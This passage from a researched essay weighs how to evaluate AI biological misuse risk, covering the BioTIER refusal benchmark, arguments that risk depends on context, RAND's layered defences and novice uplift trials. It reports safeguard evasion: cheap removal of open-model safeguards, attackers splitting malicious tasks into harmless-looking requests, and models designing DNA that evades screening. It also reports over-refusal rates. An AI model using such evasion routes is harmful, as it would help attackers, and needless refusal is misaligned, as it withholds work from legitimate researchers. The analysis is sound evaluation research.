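BioTIER tests whether a model refuses biology prompts it should refuse and answers those it should answer. A model should refuse 398 of the prompts when they come from the general public: 249 concern help with catastrophic harm, and 149 concern dual-use research, which a scientist might have good reason to do. It should answer the other 144, which are either everyday biology or harmless questions about sensitive subjects, such as biosafety or the history of bioweapons. The two groups have separate scores, so evaluators can use the same test to study threats or usability.

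Reflection AI reports that Beam refused 64.6 percent of the 398 requests it should have refused and answered 97.2 percent of the 144 it should have answered. This means it gave a substantive answer to about 141 requests in the first group and refused about four in the second. Among 13 models with openly available weights, Beam had the second-highest refusal rate on the first group, behind Meta's Muse Glimmer at 77.1 percent. It had the lowest answer rate on the second group, though the other models were only slightly higher, at 97.7 to 100 percent.

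The table compares Beam with two hypothetical models and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strictest model that Marshall and colleagues tested. The last two columns are calculated from the first two. The gap, Mahato's measure, is the refusal rate on dangerous requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones.

| Model | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Correct out of all 542 | Gap in refusal rates (percentage points) |
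|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 73.4% | 0 |
| Answers everything | 0% | 100% | 26.6% | 0 |
| Beam | 64.6% | 97.2% | 73.3% | 61.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% | 91.1% | 72.7 |

Neither column is enough on its own, because a model can get a perfect score in the first by refusing everything, which makes it useless to a biologist, or in the second by answering everything, which means it will help anyone. Pooling the prompts doesn't solve the problem. Nearly three quarters of them call for a refusal, so the model that refuses everything does about as well as Beam. Both models do badly on the gap, which weights a missed danger and a needless refusal equally. Someone worried mainly about a pandemic might strongly prefer Sonnet 4.6, while a teacher might prefer Beam because Sonnet 4.6 refuses almost a quarter of harmless questions.

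Small differences between published scores mean little. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, refused 47.1 percent of the dangerous requests in SecureBio's own study and 61.3 percent in Reflection AI's. Both studies used the March 2026 version of the benchmark, but each used a different panel of three AI models to judge refusals, which may explain part of the difference. Reflection AI's three judges were also among the models it compared.

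Beam's refusals also appear poorly targeted. It refused 67.3 percent of the requests about dual-use research but only 62.9 percent of those about catastrophic harm, which a well-targeted safeguard would refuse more often.

BioTIER found less over-refusal than the benchmark by Wintermute and colleagues. Most of the 52 models in SecureBio's study answered more than 98 percent of BioTIER's harmless prompts. GPT-5.5 answered about 98 percent or more, although it had refused 44 percent of the Routine tasks in the other benchmark. BioTIER's harmless prompts are generally shorter and more conceptual than the tasks Wintermute and colleagues adapted from published research. The two teams also score refusals differently. A detailed question about virus methods can belong to BioTIER's dual-use group, where refusing a member of the public counts as success, but Wintermute and colleagues would count refusing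 a similar research task as a failure. BioTIER's second score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model serves a working virologist.

A model can become stricter without becoming less useful. Marshall and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro twice, some weeks apart, and its refusal rate on dangerous requests rose from 45.5 to 73.5 percent while its answers to harmless ones hardly changed. Reflection AI had more trouble avoiding the tradeoff. On its own safety test, one stage of training improved Beam's performance on harmful requests by 8.3 percent but lowered its willingness to answer harmless ones by 10.5 percent. A later stage restored most of that willingness but undid about half of the improvement on harmful requests.

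### The reply from the threat side

A system can serve ordinary users well and still help the rare attacker. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered nearly all the harmless BioTIER prompts, so a test of ordinary questions alone would rank it among the best models in the study. But it refused only 5.6 percent of the dangerous prompts, the lowest rate among the 52 models. MLCommons found a similar weakness when it tried to get past the safeguards of 39 models. All of them did worse than they had in the standard safety test.

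BioTIER's graders record whether a model answers, not whether the answer is correct, so it can't show how much DeepSeek's answers would help anyone. Marshall and colleagues describe the result as an upper limit on access to information. BioTIER also doesn't test models against persistent attackers or in long conversations, so a model with a high refusal score could still answer in those situations.

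Supporters of ordinary-use testing can argue from the DeepSeek result that if one freely available model already answers 95 percent of the dangerous requests, strict refusals by other models burden biologists and barely slow an attacker. Marshall and colleagues partly agree. They say a 96 percent refusal rate matters far less when a comparably capable model with a 6 percent rate is easy to get. The argument therefore depends on whether the permissive models are comparably capable. Marshall and colleagues say open-weight models still trail the best closed ones but are steadily improving. If that gap matters for weapons work, a strict refusal by a leading model still denies an attacker some useful help.

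### What vetted access changes

Both sides could accept more if developers verified who was using a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run trusted-access programmes, which vet users before giving them advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at an event in June that such programmes could build on pharmaceutical companies' existing rules for handling dangerous biological material.

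Marshall and colleagues propose three levels of access. Developers would let only specially vetted safety testers get help with catastrophic harm, open dual-use research to verified scientists whose institutions oversee them, and leave the rest of biology open to all. An evaluator would then need to run BioTIER twice. From a public account, the model should refuse 398 prompts and answer 144. From a verified scientist's account, it should also answer the 149 dual-use prompts, so it should refuse 249 and answer 293. The refusals that hinder researchers most would then count as errors, which the present scoring doesn't allow.

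Vetting would also make it harder for a beginner without an institution to reach the dual-use material, but a scientist with bad intentions could get access with genuine credentials. Marshall and colleagues warn that people may share or fake credentials, that oversight varies between institutions, and that checking someone's identity is much easier than checking their intent. McPhillips (2026) reported for CNN, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, that the working scientists in Anthropic's five cases had got round controls meant to exclude users in certain regions. A developer that opens a model to vetted experts therefore has more reason to test what an expert could do with it.

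None of this works for a model like Beam once people have downloaded it. Reflection AI can't check who is running a copy, so it has to choose one refusal policy for both the virologist and the attacker.

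## The case that misuse risk cannot be measured in the model alone

People who want to test for attackers first and people who want to test ordinary use first both assume that an evaluator can learn how safe a model is by testing the model. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, dispute this in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay they wrote shortly after OpenAI's 2024 study of biological threats. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying who is using it and in what setting. They still support testing for misuse, but for a different purpose.

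### What an attacker can leave out

Their clearest example is phishing. A phishing email and an honest office email might both warn of an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment or linked web page, which an attacker doesn't have to show a chatbot when asking it to write the email. The model therefore lacks the information needed to distinguish the two emails. To be sure of never writing a phishing email, it would have to refuse to write any emails.

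Narayanan and Kapoor think developers might be able to fix jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its own rules. But a phishing attacker doesn't need a jailbreak, because writing a persuasive email is something the model is supposed to do.

They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. In their view, information about making pathogens is already on the internet, and the hard parts come later, in getting materials, growing cells without killing them or becoming infected, and spreading the agent. AI could help with that work, as it helps with most skilled work. But most of an attacker's questions would be about synthetic biology in general, and a student or a vaccine company would ask them too. Guaranteeing that a model never helped a bioterrorist would therefore require it to refuse all bioengineering requests.

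Even a model that never wrote anything false could help a propagandist. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on social media in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. An attacker could ask the model for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context afterwards.

The argument holds only if an attacker can leave out whatever would reveal the purpose and the remaining request looks like many honest ones. A model that tries to judge requests will then refuse some honest users and help some attackers. Wintermute and colleagues found both kinds of error with their benchmark.

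Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some content is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children and copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They originally included intimate images made without consent, but a reader pointed out that a model can't know whether the person shown has consented, so they now count such images as an example of their general rule. But they say that refusing to produce any nude images is a worthwhile tradeoff, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify.

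With that correction, the argument depends partly on how much useful work refusals would prevent. A model doesn't need to know a user's purpose if refusing everyone would prevent little useful work. Refusing all bioengineering requests would prevent far too much, but refusing a narrow set of requests about catastrophic weapons might not.

They also exclude overreliance on faulty legal or medical advice, a problem they think it makes sense to study in the model. Their argument therefore does not undermine the error counts that matter under the usability framing.

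### Four recommendations

The first recommendation is to put most defences against misuse outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a chatbot wrote the message.

The second is to assess a release's marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

Misuse risk depends on the defences already in place. Narayanan and Kapoor were part of a larger group that developed a framework for assessing this risk. The group found that openly available models added little risk in automated detection of software vulnerabilities, but substantial risk in the creation of intimate images without consent.

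Invented figures show why a test of the model alone can't supply this number. Suppose 100 people a year attempt a biological attack. Without a new model, 20 percent form a workable plan, 10 percent of those get the materials, 5 percent of those succeed in the laboratory, and 20 percent of those release the agent. The model raises the share with a workable plan to 60 percent and changes nothing else. The table shows the expected number of successful attacks a year, first with these figures and then with stricter suppliers, who let only 1 percent of those with a plan get the materials.

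| | Without the model | With the model | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent get materials | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 1 percent get materials | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.004 |

An uplift trial on planning would give a U of 3 in both rows, yet the marginal risk is ten times larger in the first row. If the model also doubled the chance of success in the laboratory, the marginal risk in the first row would rise from 0.04 to 0.10, but the trial would miss the increase because it tests only planning.

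Narayanan and Kapoor's third recommendation is that red teams should aim to find out what attackers are newly able to do, so that defenders have time to prepare. They think it pointless to ask whether someone can misuse a model, because the answer is always yes. Red teams may need to build a realistic attack from start to finish, for example by linking the steps of a hacking operation. The red team for the invented biology assistant would report which stages had become easier, and for whom, rather than pass or fail it.

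Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor want third parties to lead this work, because a developer has little reason to build the strongest attack it can. If it finds dangerous text in a model's answers, it can avoid bad press by training the model to stop producing it. If it finds that an attacker can assemble harmless-looking answers into a hacking operation, it may have no fix, and releasing the model would then mean knowingly releasing something people can use for attacks. But outsiders have interests too. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that, until shortly before they wrote, much of the evidence on language models and biological weapons came from groups funded by a few effective altruism organisations.

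Narayanan and Kapoor also favour monitoring by companies that host models. An investigator who reviews an account after the fact can consider hundreds of queries together, and sometimes an actual attack, while a model has to judge each request as it arrives. When they wrote, developers had published little about how well this monitoring worked. Anthropic's five cases from 2026 provide some evidence. In the first, the proposal's content and its military link together prompted an investigation.

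### How thin the evidence was in 2024

Kapoor also co-wrote *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* with 12 other researchers, so the review isn't wholly independent support for the essay. In it, Peppin and colleagues examined two threat models. In one, a chatbot helps somebody gather information and plan an attack. In the other, a malicious user designs a new toxin or a more dangerous pathogen with biological tools, which are specialised AI models trained on data such as protein or DNA sequences.

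For the chatbot threat model, they tabulated four studies, beginning with the 2023 classroom exercise. RAND had 45 people work in teams on attack plans, some with the internet alone and some with a chatbot as well, and found no statistically significant difference between the plans. OpenAI's study of GPT-4, with 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates, also found no statistically significant difference. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but did not say how many people took part or whether the result was significant. The contractor Gryphon Scientific was involved in every study except the classroom exercise.

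Peppin and colleagues concluded that chatbots of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with the internet. This was a little stronger than their evidence supports. A small trial can miss a real effect, and the caption to their table describes every result from studies with an internet comparison as non-significant, although the table lists the significance of the Claude 3 result as unclear. Their criticism of the studies' scope is more convincing. They knew of no empirical study that linked better information to success at the later stages of an attack.

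Peppin and colleagues found even less evidence of danger from biological tools. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had limits that made its predictions hard to use even in drug design. The tools also needed skilled users and scarce data, so the researchers thought the risk came mainly from states and other sophisticated users. They knew of no case of anyone using such a tool to cause real harm.

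### Which of those conclusions still hold

The judgement that language models posed no immediate risk quickly went out of date. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that by April 2025 OpenAI considered its models close to "high risk". According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the company described GPT-5.2 that December as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that its 2025 models were well below being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It says it can't give the same assurance about its current models.

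These are developers' judgements, and much of the change is from "no" to "we can't be sure". They don't show that Peppin and colleagues misread the models of 2024, and Peppin and colleagues warned against applying their findings to future models.

The review's separation of chatbots from biological tools is also dated. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an important step in drug development, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). A general model can now do some of the design work that once required an expert with specialised software. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that combining general models with biological tools may create capabilities that are not readily apparent when evaluators test each alone. This weakens the review's reassurance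 but supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because evaluators would then need to test a model together with its tools.

Peppin and colleagues' main recommendation, to analyse the whole threat chain, still stands. In War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, a researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering writes that AI tools already beat experts at certain design tasks and let moderately skilled people change the properties of existing viruses. But the researcher maintains that the tools can't invent a virus from nothing, and that nobody can manufacture one without access to vital parts of the biological supply chain. How far chatbots can replace hands-on skill is still disputed.

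### Assessing biological tools without testing them

Peppin and colleagues also wanted evaluators to pay more attention to specialised biological models. Testing them all may not be practical. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recommends that the British government first review the scientific literature and consult experts, and test tools directly only where that leaves an important question open (Smith, Rose and colleagues, *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*).

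Evaluators can reuse many tests across chatbots because chatbots are similar enough, but biological tools differ too much for this. A test of whether a protein-design tool can produce new toxins is useless for a tool that assembles genomes. Each tool may also require a tester with different expertise.

Choosing which tools to test is also hard. Universities and firms of all kinds build biological tools, whereas a few companies build the leading chatbots. Regulators can't easily identify dangerous biological tools by the amount of computation used to train them. AlphaFold 2 took about 3 × 10²¹ operations to train, roughly 33,000 times fewer than the 10²⁶ threshold policymakers had adopted for general models. And without knowing which stage of weapons development holds attackers back most, nobody can tell which kind of tool would help them most.

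Under the proposal, assessors would sort tools into categories and judge each from published results and interviews. If a category looked dangerous but the literature didn't establish whether it was, specialists would red-team some of its tools. Anything harmful they found could become an automated test for later tools, and a bad result on that test could prompt more red teaming.

Smith and colleagues don't assume that every assessment should end in a test, because building one can spread hazardous knowledge. They think a test is unlikely to justify its cost and risk if the existing literature is enough to decide whether to restrict a tool.

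A survey of many tools can also reveal patterns that a test of one tool would miss. According to Transformer, RAND and the Centre found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and whether it was openly available. But scientists mostly publish what a tool does in its intended use, so assessors who rely on the literature could miss an ability that nobody has looked for, or one that appears only when a chatbot operates the tool.

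### Where a model test fits among RAND's layers

Such results could fit into the larger risk assessment in RAND's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (2026). The report maps the actions that could lead to an AI-enabled biological attack and proposes nine measures, in four layers, to interrupt them. The right-hand column of the table is an inference about what model tests could add, and does not come from RAND.

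| Layer | RAND's measures | What a model test could add |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Three measures, including safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive AI systems | How much help a model gives once its safeguards are gone |
| Materials | Wider screening of products and customers | Whether a model helps buyers avoid screening |
| Detection | Real-time monitoring of model use; sharing of warning signs between companies and governments | Which patterns of use deserve an investigator's attention |
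| Response | Early warning, attribution of attacks and rapid outbreak response | Which kinds of attack are becoming easier, and how fast |

Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6 included a test of the kind the materials row describes, a SecureBio exercise in designing DNA that would both assemble correctly and escape suppliers' screening. Transformer reports that every model tested could do one or the other, but none could reliably do both. A supplier can use that result to judge how long its current screening will remain effective.

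Each layer's importance depends on the attacker. Cutting off information or materials may stop a person working alone with little money or training. A state can get round these barriers, so RAND hopes to deter it by raising the cost of an attack and the chance of getting caught. Steph Guerra, the report's lead author, says in a RAND interview that model safeguards alone won't slow down a sophisticated state weapons programme. Her team also found that removing the safeguards of open models was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She calls model evaluations snapshots that help show where AI might help an attacker but can't show the risk of a complete attack.

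According to a RAND podcast (2026), RAND's strategy report concentrates on events at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, which caused about 7 million confirmed deaths. Measures chosen for a disaster of that size may do little about a toxin that poisons 50 people. RAND also acknowledges that some safeguards will take years to build and that several lose their effect if the United States acts alone.

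### What a model's ability still changes

Defenders of model testing can accept that all these layers matter and reply that a more capable model increases the number of people each layer has to stop. In the invented example, 20 people a year reach suppliers with a workable plan before the model's release, and 60 do afterwards. Screening that stops 90 percent lets through two people a year before the release and six after it. To keep the number at two, suppliers would have to stop about 97 percent. They can't prepare for that unless somebody has measured what the model does.

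Defences outside the model may also be missing. Email scanners have had decades to improve, but the publication Transformer reported that, as of February 2026, no US rule required synthetic DNA companies to screen their orders. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the "vast majority" of what would reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI. Until someone does that work, refusals and filters matter more, even though they are imperfect.

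Some requests do reveal their purpose. Anthropic regards openly stated malice as a sign that an attacker isn't very sophisticated, and unsophisticated attackers most need a chatbot's help. A separate case in its September 2026 report involved malware aimed at Iranians. Claude refused nine of ten direct requests that were plainly malicious, but the safeguards were less consistent when the individual requests looked harmless. Refusals can stop a careless attacker, but a careful one can get around them by making requests that look harmless, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted.

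A developer can also limit what a model does without judging anyone's purpose, for example by having it refuse every member of the public the kind of help that BioTIER classes as catastrophic. Manheim suggests leaving the microbiology of infectious diseases out of training data, and thinks the loss to research is probably worth it. Vetted access instead supplies part of the context that the model lacks. For a hosted model, these measures give the developer options between refusing all bioengineering requests and refusing none.

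### Evidence that would decide between the views

Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that there have been too few biological attacks to show whether lack of knowledge is what prevents more of them. A controlled trial could provide better evidence. Participants would attempt harmless versions of several linked stages of an attack, including ordering materials. Half would have access to the model, and half of each group would face strict supplier screening. If strict screening stopped nearly everyone, with or without the model, money spent on screening would probably do more good than refining the model's refusals further. If people with the model got past strict screening noticeably more often, a risk assessment that left out the model's ability would be badly wrong.

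Another study could test the claim about missing context directly. Reviewers would judge biology requests whose purpose the researchers already knew, seeing first a single request, then the whole account history, and then the user's verified identity and institution. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, reviewers would judge poorly from single requests and much better from the fuller record. If single requests were enough to identify the most dangerous cases, model-level refusals would be more useful than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest.

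The fuller record might not be enough either. In the bird flu case, Anthropic had thousands of messages from one researcher and a good idea of the institutional setting, and it still does not claim to know that the researcher meant harm. If that is typical of expert users, monitoring will often fail for the same reason that refusals do, and protection will depend more on controls on materials and on outbreak response.

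## Whether test scores predict what people can do in a laboratory

Developers often use scores on question benchmarks, which take far less time than a trial with people, to judge how much protection a model needs. Leading models have outscored expert virologists since 2025 on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), one of the most common benchmarks in biology. But in the largest laboratory trial published so far, beginners who had such models completed the main sequence of tasks no more often than beginners who had only the internet. The trial was too small to rule out an effect, so it doesn't prove that the benchmark is misleading.

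### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

SecureBio uses the VCT to measure practical knowledge of virology, especially the ability to work out why an experiment has failed. Its 322 questions cover dual-use methods, but SecureBio left out openly hazardous material, so the questions are only a proxy for weapons work. According to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a critique by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, many questions include images, and the writers tried to choose problems that nobody could solve by searching the internet.

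Each question comes with a list of statements, and the test-taker has to select all the true ones and none of the false ones. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, who used the VCT and similar tests in a trial, put the number of statements at between 4 and 10. A partly correct answer earns nothing. On a question with five statements, the chance of guessing correctly is

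(1/2)⁵ ≈ 0.03

or about 3 percent.

Virologists who answered questions in their own specialities got 22.1 percent right. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could consult anything except a language model or a colleague. At work, a virologist can spend days on a problem and ask colleagues for help. The score is useful for comparison with models, but it is a poor measure of how well virologists do their jobs.

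*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the best model scored 43.8 percent in the test's first results. SecureBio measured 52.0 percent for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to selected organisations that June, scored about 54 percent, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Both of these later models outscored every expert who had taken the test.

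Earlier progress was faster. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, compared 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 and found that the top score on the VCT's text-only questions rose more than fourfold. Anthropic says Claude went from below the expert score to comfortably above it within a year. Models that anyone can download have passed it too. Reflection AI reports 52 percent for Beam on the text-only questions, level with DeepSeek V4 Pro, against 21.1 percent for experts. (Scores on the text-only questions and on the full test aren't directly comparable.)

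The all-or-nothing scoring makes differences look larger than they are. If every question had five statements and a test-taker judged each one separately with the same accuracy, a score of 22 percent would mean judging 74 percent of the statements correctly (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22), and a score of 54 percent would mean judging about 88 percent correctly. The model, which scored about two and a half times as high as the experts, would still make fewer than half as many errors, but the gap in accuracy would be narrower than the gap in scores.

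### Why a low score tells an evaluator more than a high one

Like other benchmarks of this kind, the VCT works best for ruling out risk. Epoch AI considers a low score a good sign that a model adds little biological risk, but calls a high score "highly ambiguous". Even if a model can explain why an experiment failed, a beginner still has to notice the problem, describe it and fix it by hand.

A low score is stronger evidence than a high one, as some invented figures show. An evaluator starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that a new model would let beginners do dangerous laboratory work. A model that could do so would outscore the experts 98 percent of the time, and a model that couldn't would outscore them half the time. If the new model outscores the experts, the evaluator's estimate rises from 10 to about 18 percent. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to about 0.4 percent.

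A low score is evidence of what a model can't do only if the model tried to answer. If evaluators count refusals as wrong answers, as Zhang and colleagues did on one of their tests, a cautious model can appear to lack knowledge it has.

The larger problem is that the leading models no longer get low scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scores so far above the experts that evaluators can't use the VCT to rule out danger, and they would learn little about what a beginner could do with the model if its score rose further, from 54 to 60 percent. Epoch AI still gives the VCT more weight than other benchmarks, because it thinks beating experts on such a difficult and practical test lends "special credibility" to the claim that models could help amateurs.

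Epoch AI criticizes the developers' other tests more harshly. It regards benchmarks as the only tests in use whose published results outsiders can interpret clearly, because outsiders can usually examine sample questions. For the other tests, it found too little information to tell what a reported result meant. If a developer runs a trial with people but publishes only a summary, outsiders may learn less from it than from a benchmark, even though the trial was a closer test of what people can do in a laboratory.

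### What novices achieved at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested whether people could extract the models' knowledge. They recruited 57 novices and used eight benchmarks, including the VCT. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long computing task, with or without models. Participants with models could use several at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. They had 1.5 to 13 hours for each task.

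With models, the novices did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues summarise the result by saying that they were 4.16 times as accurate as the controls, with a 95 percent interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The interval belongs to an odds ratio, however, which compares the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). The controls were right about 5 percent of the time, so the arithmetic is

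(5 ÷ 95) × 4.16 ≈ 0.22

and odds of 0.22 correspond to an accuracy of about 18 percent. This fits the adjusted figure in the study, which is just over 17 percent. Accuracy itself therefore rose about three and a half times, which is still a large effect.

On the VCT, novices scored 5.1 percent with the internet alone and 27.7 percent with models. Assuming five statements per question, they went from judging 55 percent of statements correctly, barely better than chance, to judging 77 percent correctly. Novices with models also beat the experts' 22.2 percent, and they outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert score. But the novices had up to 90 minutes for each VCT question, while the experts had at most 30.

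Models failed to help on only one benchmark, a long virology design task. Participants scored 58.2 percent without models and 53.4 percent with them. Everyone had received the main research paper they needed, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this turned the task into a reading exercise. If so, models may have helped on the other benchmarks partly by helping participants find the right source. A mistake in the participants' instructions makes this result less reliable than the others.

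The models usually scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, novices with models scored 42.2 percent and the best model alone scored 60.5 percent. Novices with models did better on some tests, such as Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, where they scored 27.8 percent and the best model alone scored 21.1 percent.

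One likely reason for the usual pattern is that people overruled good advice from the models. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models, and those who deferred to the models more tended to do better. A model's own benchmark score can therefore overstate how much it will help a beginner, even before any laboratory work begins.

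The novices were also overconfident. When participants with models said they were 100 percent confident, they were right about 45 percent of the time. A confident mistake that would lose them one question on a computer test can waste a week of work and the materials in a laboratory.

The study's results may not fully apply to other beginners. All the written-question results, including those on the VCT, come from the same ten people, and some participants already had experience evaluating models or writing prompts for them.

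### What novices achieved in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the laboratory counterpart with models of the same generation. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant methods. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use a chatbot. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models' safety filters were off.

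Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked on five harmless tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and had them choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

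Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues chose the main outcome, which was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed all three (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent). Dividing the first rate by the second gives a risk ratio of 0.79, with a 95 percent interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

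Other measures were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, the share of participants who reached the step was higher in the model group.

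Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. On this analysis, there is an 85.5 percent chance that AI helps at all. The estimate uses much more data than the main outcome, but it deserves less trust than an analysis planned in advance.

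The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell these models, and the Forum had a representative on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. The advance registration and the blind assessment also made it hard for anyone to influence the result.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares the study by Zhang and colleagues with laboratory findings and infers that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The inference is reasonable, and the difference between the two trials is probably too large to be due to chance alone. But the trials also differed in participants, time limits and definitions of success, so manual skill may not fully explain the difference.

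### How many people the trial would have needed

A trial's statistical power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually want at least 80 percent power, with no more than a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

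Here p₁ is the success rate without models and p₂ the rate with them. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent limit on false alarms and the 0.84 to 80 percent power. If models doubled the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, then

n = 7.84 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) ÷ 0.066² ≈ 317

or roughly 320 people in each group. Hong and colleagues had less than a quarter of that. They tested only for an improvement and not for a change in either direction, which lowers the requirement to about 250, still more than three times what they had.

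The table applies the same formula to other cases, rounded to the nearest ten.

| Success without models | Success with models | Ratio | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 9.4% | 1.42 | 1,500 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 2 | 320 |
| 6.6% | 19.8% | 3 | 100 |
| 18.8% | 37.6% | 2 | 90 |
| 30% | 60% | 2 | 40 |

The trial was small because its planners expected many more people to finish. They assumed that 18.8 percent would complete the core tasks without models and 40.4 percent with them, and 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a gap that wide. In a separate survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12 percent without models and 27 percent with them. Both the planners and the survey respondents overestimated how well beginners would do, with or without AI.

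Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that, at the completion rate they saw, their trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect if the models doubled the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance if the models tripled them.

The result is evidence against very large effects. A fivefold increase would have meant about 25 people in the model group completing the core tasks, and only four of 77 did. The 95 percent interval for that completion rate is about 2 to 13 percent, so beginners with mid-2025 models and eight weeks in a ready-made laboratory would usually fail. But the trial can't distinguish a doubling of the completion rate from no effect, or even from a decrease.

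The study also can't show how the models would affect a complete attempt, because participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of using the product of one in the next. Hong and colleagues caution against using their figures as a worst case for frontier models, since later models, better tools and more practised users could change the outcome.

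### Ten volunteers at Los Alamos

An earlier, far smaller trial points the other way. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Over about three days, the volunteers tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five could use only the internet.

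On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 got through all three days, compared with one of the five without it. If the model had made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The gap narrowed after a second attempt, when the totals were four of five with o1 and three of five without it. A chemical test then confirmed the protein for three people in the o1 group and two in the other.

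Specialists helped volunteers who got stuck, which probably raised success in both groups and may have hidden some of the model's effect. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the trial a pilot and say it lacked the power for statistically significant results.

The observations of how people worked may be more useful than the counts. They revealed two problems that a written benchmark would have missed. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, the model kept telling volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. That problem seemed to go away with the o1 model, but its answers were so detailed that reading them slowed people down.

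They argue from this experience that uplift studies shouldn't aim for formal significance tests at all, because people and settings vary too much. They would prefer that researchers record in detail where people go wrong and what the model does at that point. A developer could use such records to find where a safeguard would help most, such as in instructions for operating particular equipment. But a developer deciding whether a model needs strict protection also has to know roughly how large the effect is, which a study of ten people can't show.

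They also recommend procedures that almost nobody can complete without AI, because a model has little room to improve results if most of the comparison group succeeds. But the trial by Hong and colleagues shows that when nearly everyone fails in both groups, a doubling of the success rate can't be distinguished from chance. A very hard procedure is therefore better suited to detecting dramatic uplift. Based on the table, a doubling is easier to detect at a stage that perhaps 30 percent of beginners reach unaided, although success at an easier stage is weaker evidence about whether someone could make a weapon.

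### The dispute over tacit knowledge

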